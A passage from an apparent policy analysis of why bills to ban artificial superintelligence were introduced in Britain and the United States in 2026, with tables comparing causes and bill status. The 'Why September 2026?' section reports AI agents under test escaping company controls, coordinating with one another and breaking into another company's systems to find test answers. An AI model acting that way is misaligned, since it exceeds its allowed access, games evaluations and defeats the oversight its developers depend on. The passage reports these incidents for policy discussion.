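Some people who take the danger seriously did not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". He had recently called for an "enforceable, verifiable" AI deal between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Both could prefer a different policy without believing that alignment was close to being solved.

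### Why September 2026?

The sponsors said they were responding to events of that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the company's controls, coordinated with one another, and broke into another AI company's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to Senator Bernie Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that Casar led dozens of lawmakers in August in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and later complained that executives had not answered most of the questions.

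These incidents fit the description of a focusing event fairly well. They were sudden, companies admitted them, and campaigners were ready to use them. They also gave officials something more concrete than an expert's argument about a future machine. But they harmed computer systems rather than people, and the AI involved was not superintelligent. An official could reasonably conclude that companies needed better security without wanting a ban.

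Other explanations are possible. Company leaders were also issuing warnings. Sam Altman said around the start of September that OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". The sponsors also cited past promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or delay development if their technology became too dangerous, and said the bill would hold the companies to those promises.

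Elections may have mattered too. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives considered the ban a priority for Congress and for possible presidential candidates. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. Two other Democrats often mentioned as candidates, the governors of Maryland and California, announced AI measures that month. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment had also risen, from 41 percent in 2025 to 53 percent in 2026, according to the AP-NORC poll that Cappelletti cites.

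A comparison with spring 2023, when no senator at the AI hearing offered to write a bill for a pause, helps to narrow this down:

| Possible cause | Spring 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from company leaders | Yes | Yes, with more support for a way to slow the industry |
| Public support for stopping or delaying some AI | Yes, 69 percent for a six-month pause | Yes, 64 percent in the institute's 2025 poll |
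| Publicised escapes from company controls | No | Yes |
| A detailed ban ready to introduce | No | Yes, in Britain |
| Presidential hopefuls competing over AI | No | Yes, in the United States |

Warnings and public support existed in 2023, but no bill followed, so they can't explain the timing by themselves. The other three causes are harder to separate because they occurred close together. Elections can't be the whole explanation, since Britain had no general election due and its bill came first.

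In Britain, support for a ban came before the incidents. A peer had proposed one in January, and Sobel had tried in March to give ministers emergency powers to shut down AI systems. He would probably have introduced another measure in 2026 without the incidents, but they may have brought him more signatures.

The incidents probably mattered more in the United States. In March Sanders quoted the call for a prohibition but proposed a moratorium on data centres. By September he was proposing the prohibition itself. On the day he announced it, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Politicians who disagreed about the remedy were responding to the same problem at the same time, which suggests that the incidents had attracted their attention. Their choice between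 a ban and voluntary guidelines must have depended on something else, such as their existing views about regulation.

### Bills and laws

By early December 2026, no national legislature had passed a ban on superintelligence. The British and American proposals had reached these stages:

| Measure | Effect if passed | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act, March | Stops construction of AI data centres until Congress passes other laws | Introduced, not passed |
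| Stop Rogue AI Act, September | Voluntary guidelines for AI agents | Introduced, not passed |
| Artificial Superintelligence Bill, September | Bans superintelligence in Britain | Introduced, opposed by the government |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI in the United States | Introduced, not passed |

Introducing a bill is easy, and most bills fail. The three American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. A week after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump instead signed the voluntary White House Accord with six AI companies.

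In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. The ban would last "until we have better control on the situation", and he thought it might win some Republican votes. Unlike the permanent ban he introduced in September, this one would include a condition for ending it, as the 2025 statement does.
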